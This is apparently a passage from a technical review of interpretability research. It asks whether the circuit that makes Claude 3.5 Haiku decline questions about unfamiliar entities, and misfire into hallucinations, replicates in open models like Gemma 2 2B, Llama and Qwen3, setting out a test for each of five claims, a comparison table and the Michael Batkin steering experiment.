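A model that abstains by default could show late correction and lack a confabulation latent, so neither finding is evidence against claims 2 and 3. Qwen3's behaviour on PopQA does make it hard to extend the two claims to that model, because it shows little sign of a default tendency to abstain that familiarity would need to inhibit.

The edits by Ferrando and colleagues in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are more informative than any refusal rate because they change one signal at a time. If a model abstains by default, it should still decline after the unfamiliarity signal is deleted, and adding a familiarity signal should make it answer. If it answers by default, deleting the unfamiliarity signal should make it answer, and adding familiarity should do little. Deleting the unfamiliarity signal reduced abstention in both models, and adding familiarity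 had little or no effect, which fits answering by default better.

Both models therefore look more like they are wired to answer by default, whereas Kazei classifies them as abstaining by default. The evidence is not decisive, because the deleted direction may also help to produce the apology itself, and the known-entity latent may be too weak to overcome a default. Che and Li's class-mean edits can't resolve this, since moving a known entity towards the unknown average probably lowers R and raises U, in which case both wirings predict that the model will decline to answer.

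## What a replication of the Claude circuit in an open model would have to show

Only Anthropic can rerun the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so anyone else attempting a replication has to use a different model. Researchers use "replication" to mean at least three different things, and only one of them would show that another model has the same circuit.

### Same latents, same kind of direction, same pathway

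The most direct replication repeats a study on the same model and latents. Che and Li did this for Gemma 2 2B. They used the entities and labels that Ferrando and colleagues had released, but asked 400 questions instead of 100. Steering with the unknown-entity latent again made the model decline to answer. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke or a bug, but this replication is not evidence about other models.

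A researcher can also look for the same kind of direction in a new model. Vicentino found one in Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better.

The most demanding replication would find the same causal pathway, with matching features influencing one another in the same order and with the same sign. The clearest example comes from factual recall rather than abstention. When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before the answer, Austin. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, found Texas features in the same role in the Gemma 2 2B base model. They multiplied the values of these features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their values on a matching prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento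 (30%). The multipliers are large, as they were in the Claude experiment, but the intermediate step seems to exist in both models.

A replication of the default-refusal circuit has to be of this last kind and test each of the five claims about Claude separately.

### A test for each claim

A replication would first have to show that the familiarity features separate known from unknown entities, including entities not used to select the features, and do so better than spelling or popularity could. Spelling is easier to rule out, because one can train a classifier on letter sequences alone and check that the features outperform it. To rule out popularity, one could test the features on entities that appear about equally often in text, only some of which the model can describe. A feature that tracked only how common a name is would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these entities.

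Kazei ran a related test on whole questions. On 153 obscure questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations predicted which answers would be correct 2.5 points less accurately than the best classifier given only the prompt. On PopQA, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the prompt-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei applied the Llama probe to a different question set, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain a fairly general signal of whether it will answer correctly, although popularity may explain part of it.

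**Claim 2: a default drive from the chat format.** The test is to remove all evidence about the name and see whether the model still declines. If A is the total input to the abstention features,

default drive = A(chat format on, name signals off) − A(chat format off, name signals off)

In the invented example used earlier for Claude, the chat format contributes a default drive of 3, an unfamiliar name contributes 2, and the threshold is 1. Switching off the name signals lowers the total from 5 to 3, which is still enough to keep the abstention features active and make the model decline. Switching off the chat-format features as well lowers the total to 0. If the chat format contributed only 0.5, switching off the name signals alone would leave the total below the threshold, and the model would answer.

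The experimenter has to set the name signals to zero, not to a negative multiple like the −20 used on Claude.

**Claim 3: inhibition by familiarity.** Some familiarity feature must have a negative connection to the abstention features. For two transcoder features at the same token,

contribution = source activation × (vector the source writes · vector the target reads)

If the source has an activation of 4 and the dot product is −1, the source contributes −4. When the two features are at different tokens, the calculation must also include the attention heads that carry the signal between them.

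A replication would then have to check the connection in the model itself, with attention free to change. Switching off the familiarity features on a famous name should reactivate the abstention features, and raising the familiarity features on an unfamiliar name should suppress the abstention features. If the reply changed but the abstention features didn't, familiarity would be affecting the reply in some other way, perhaps by helping the model recall a fact.

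The fourth claim is that abstention features cause the model to decline. Adding these features at their ordinary values should make it decline, and removing them should make it answer. The test should cover the whole group of features, not just one.

Latent 2191 in Qwen3-1.7B, which promotes the refusal opening "As", shows why the size of the edit matters. In Kazei's experiment, a push of 200 along its direction had almost no effect on the opening, while a push of 750 produced a refusal opening on all 30 questions. The latent's average activation on real refusals is 268. If its direction has length one, a push matching that average is near the bottom of the range where the effect begins, so the result at 750 is weak evidence of what the latent does at ordinary values.

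**Testing claim 5 (misfires)** requires a sample of hallucinations that the model produced without any edit. For each one, the experimenter would check that the model can't recall the fact when asked in other ways, that the familiarity features are active, and that the abstention features are not. Lowering familiarity to a value typical of unknown entities should then make the model decline. The experimenter would report the share of hallucinations that pass these tests, because some will have other causes, as Claude's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy may have had.

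### How far the open models have got

No open model has passed the full test for claims 2 to 5. In the table, "supported" means only that some experiment favours the claim, and "weakly" means that the result has an obvious alternative explanation. The table also includes Claude for comparison.

| Model | 1. Familiarity features | 2. Abstains by default | 3. Familiarity inhibits abstention | 4. Abstention features produce the decline | 5. Misfires |
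|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Supported: activations on four names | Weakly supported: graph connections, no edit to the chat format | Supported: strong steering made it answer | Supported: strong steering worked both ways | Weakly supported: one example |
| Gemma 2 2B | Supported: held-out entities of four types | Weakly contradicted: declines less without the unfamiliarity direction | Weakly supported: adding familiarity has a small effect | Supported: steering turned some wrong answers into refusals | Untested: no natural case traced |
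| Llama 3.1 8B | Supported: latents respond correctly to most new songs | Weakly contradicted: same deletion result as Gemma | Weakly contradicted: adding familiarity had no effect | Untested: no abstention features isolated | Untested: no natural case traced |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weakly supported: signal of correct answers, not of familiar names | Untested: high refusal rate only | Untested: no familiarity edit | Weakly supported: steering stopped 3 of 15 refusals | Untested: no natural case traced |
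| Qwen3-1.7B | Untested: probes targeted refusals and errors | Weakly contradicted: almost never declines on PopQA | Untested: no familiarity edit | Supported: steering away from refusal produced answers | Untested: no natural case traced |
| Gemma-4-12B | Supported: separates famous from invented names | Untested: no edit to the chat format | Supported: steering ended refusals | Weakly supported: steering worked mainly in one direction | Untested: made-up biographies came from steering |
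| Qwen3.6-27B | Supported: one latent works across entity types | Untested: no edit to the chat format | Untested: study measured calibration | Untested: no abstention features isolated | Untested: errors came from removing latents |

The evidence is strongest for claim 1. For claim 2, all the relevant results in the open models suggest that abstaining is not the default, but none comes from the edit that would settle the question. The entries for claim 3 describe only effects on behaviour, because none of these studies traced a connection.

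### Why the results are hard to compare

The studies differ in what they count as an unknown entity. Ferrando and colleagues count entities whose attributes the model got wrong, most of which are real. Galeone and colleagues mainly used invented entities. Even on their own questions, the unedited Gemma 2 2B chat model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 60%. A difference of 20 percentage points between two models would therefore mean little if the studies had used different questions.

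Studies also count abstentions differently. In Che and Li's replication, the original phrase search and the model judge almost agreed on replies generated without steering (130 and 132 abstentions out of 400), but after steering the phrase search counted many more abstentions than the judge. Checking the phrase search only on replies without steering would have missed this disagreement.

The probability that a reply begins with "I", the measure used for Claude, has a similar weakness, because most of the refusal openings Kazei induced in Qwen did not become full refusals. The length limit on replies could also matter, because a model may apologise first and answer later. Che and Li allowed at most 32 new tokens in their main tests, and Kazei allowed 64.

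Steering strengths don't transfer between models. Galeone and colleagues needed a coefficient of 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 in Llama 3.2 1B. In Kazei's study, steering Gemma 2 2B with a vector many times longer than the residual-stream activation turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 30% to 40% when the vector was at most as long as the activation. It would help if studies reported the size of each edit both as a fraction of the activation's length and as a multiple of the normal difference between activations for known and unknown entities.

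Where the edit is made matters as much, and different studies edit the name, the end of the prompt, or both. Layer numbering also varies. What Ferrando and colleagues call the input to layer 15 is the output of layer 14 in the Gemma Scope release, so someone who copied the number without checking the convention would edit the wrong layer.

Many of these studies use SAEs trained on base models, which can miss abstention features that appeared during chat training. So a negative result from one of these SAEs is weak evidence against the Claude circuit.

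### What open circuit tracing has covered

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing. Much of this work uses circuit-tracer, the open-source library by Hanna and colleagues. The library loads a model and its transcoders, traces what contributed to the most likely next tokens, and prunes the result to a graph that a person can read and label. The user can then set any feature to a new value and see how the output changes.

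The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ready-made transcoders exist for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. The library shares the main limits of the Claude study, which are fixed attention patterns and unexplained transcoder errors. When Hanna and colleagues published the library, they noted that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusal systematically.

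Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already largely understood. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had identified the neurons responsible. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for the model and found features that promote large numbers, as expected. But some of them hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790, although the original neurons would have suppressed 62 in that case. A transcoder can find relevant features and still represent the mechanism differently from the original model. If a replication in an open model finds no inhibitory connection, the connection could still exist in the model and be missing only from the transcoder.

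Other projects have made tracing faster or more complete. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) labelled graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages in Gemma 2 2B. Ratings from a language model narrowed these to ten for manual review, and two of the ten proved interesting. *ADAG* (2026) traced circuits in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which does decline questions about unknown entities, but its test cases were state capitals, harmful medical advice and addition. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include interpretable attention components. These components could help show how a signal travels from a name to the start of the reply.

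None of this work traces an inhibitory connection from familiarity to abstention, and no published graph seems to show one in Gemma, Llama or Qwen. Gemma Scope 2 could support such a study in Gemma 3 because it includes transcoders and covers the chat models. Llama 3.2 1B is another good candidate because its chat version declined so selectively in Galeone and colleagues' comparison. A researcher would first have to check that the available transcoders describe that chat version well.

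### Michael Batkin in Gemma, in English and Arabic

One experiment with circuit-tracer used Michael Batkin, an unknown entity from the Claude study. The experimenter gave the Gemma 2 2B base model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and the most likely next word was "golf" (12.1%). The experimenter then found 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt at several multiples of their natural values. In an Arabic version, the experimenter measured the probability of the word for "ball".

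| Multiple of natural value | "Basketball" in English | "Ball" in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| 3 | – | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | – |

At twice the natural value, basketball became the most likely answer in English. The Arabic version stopped working at that value, and at higher values the model produced words from German, Spanish and other languages. In another Arabic prompt, features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at twice their natural value, although they promoted Dubai, where the model wrongly places the tower when asked in Arabic.

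These edits were much closer to natural values than those in Claude, but they don't test the same circuit. A base model has no trained habit of declining. Gemma was already guessing a sport for Batkin before the edit, so the experiment changed which sport it guessed rather than turning a refusal into an answer. The added features also include everything specific to Jordan, so they probably encode "basketball" too. The Arabic measure is even less precise, because the Arabic names for both football and basketball begin with the word for "ball".

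Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29. Removing 106 features that were active for three famous people and for none of the unknown ones had less effect than removing 535 random features, although the difference in number makes that comparison hard to interpret. The experiment therefore gives no evidence for a small group of general familiarity features. It used random controls only for removing features, not for adding them.

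### Claude has not passed these tests either

It would be unfair to hold open models to a standard that the original Claude result hasn't met. Nobody has published results from editing Claude's chat-format features on a question about an unknown person, or from copying ordinary feature values between matched questions. If someone ran Che and Li's tests on Claude's "known answer" features, the effects might be as small as those of the Gemma latents.

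A failed replication in an open model therefore doesn't show that the model works differently from Claude. To show a difference, researchers would have to apply the same test to both models and have some evidence that the method could have found the circuit if it were there. The capitals example could provide that evidence. If a set of transcoders recovered the Texas step in a chat model but found no inhibition of its abstention features, the negative result would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the circuit.

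Llama 3.1 8B is the best candidate so far for a real difference from Claude, because strengthening familiarity did not reduce declining as it did in Claude. Even here, the methods differ. The Claude edit used a group of features from a transcoder trained partly on fine-tuning data, while the Llama edit used one latent from a base-model SAE. The small Qwen3 models may also differ from Claude in behaviour, but measuring that difference would require Claude's refusal rate on PopQA.

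Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the test for claim 2 on the Batkin prompt. If setting the "unknown name" features to zero made Claude answer, the case for default abstention would be weak even in the model where researchers first reported it.
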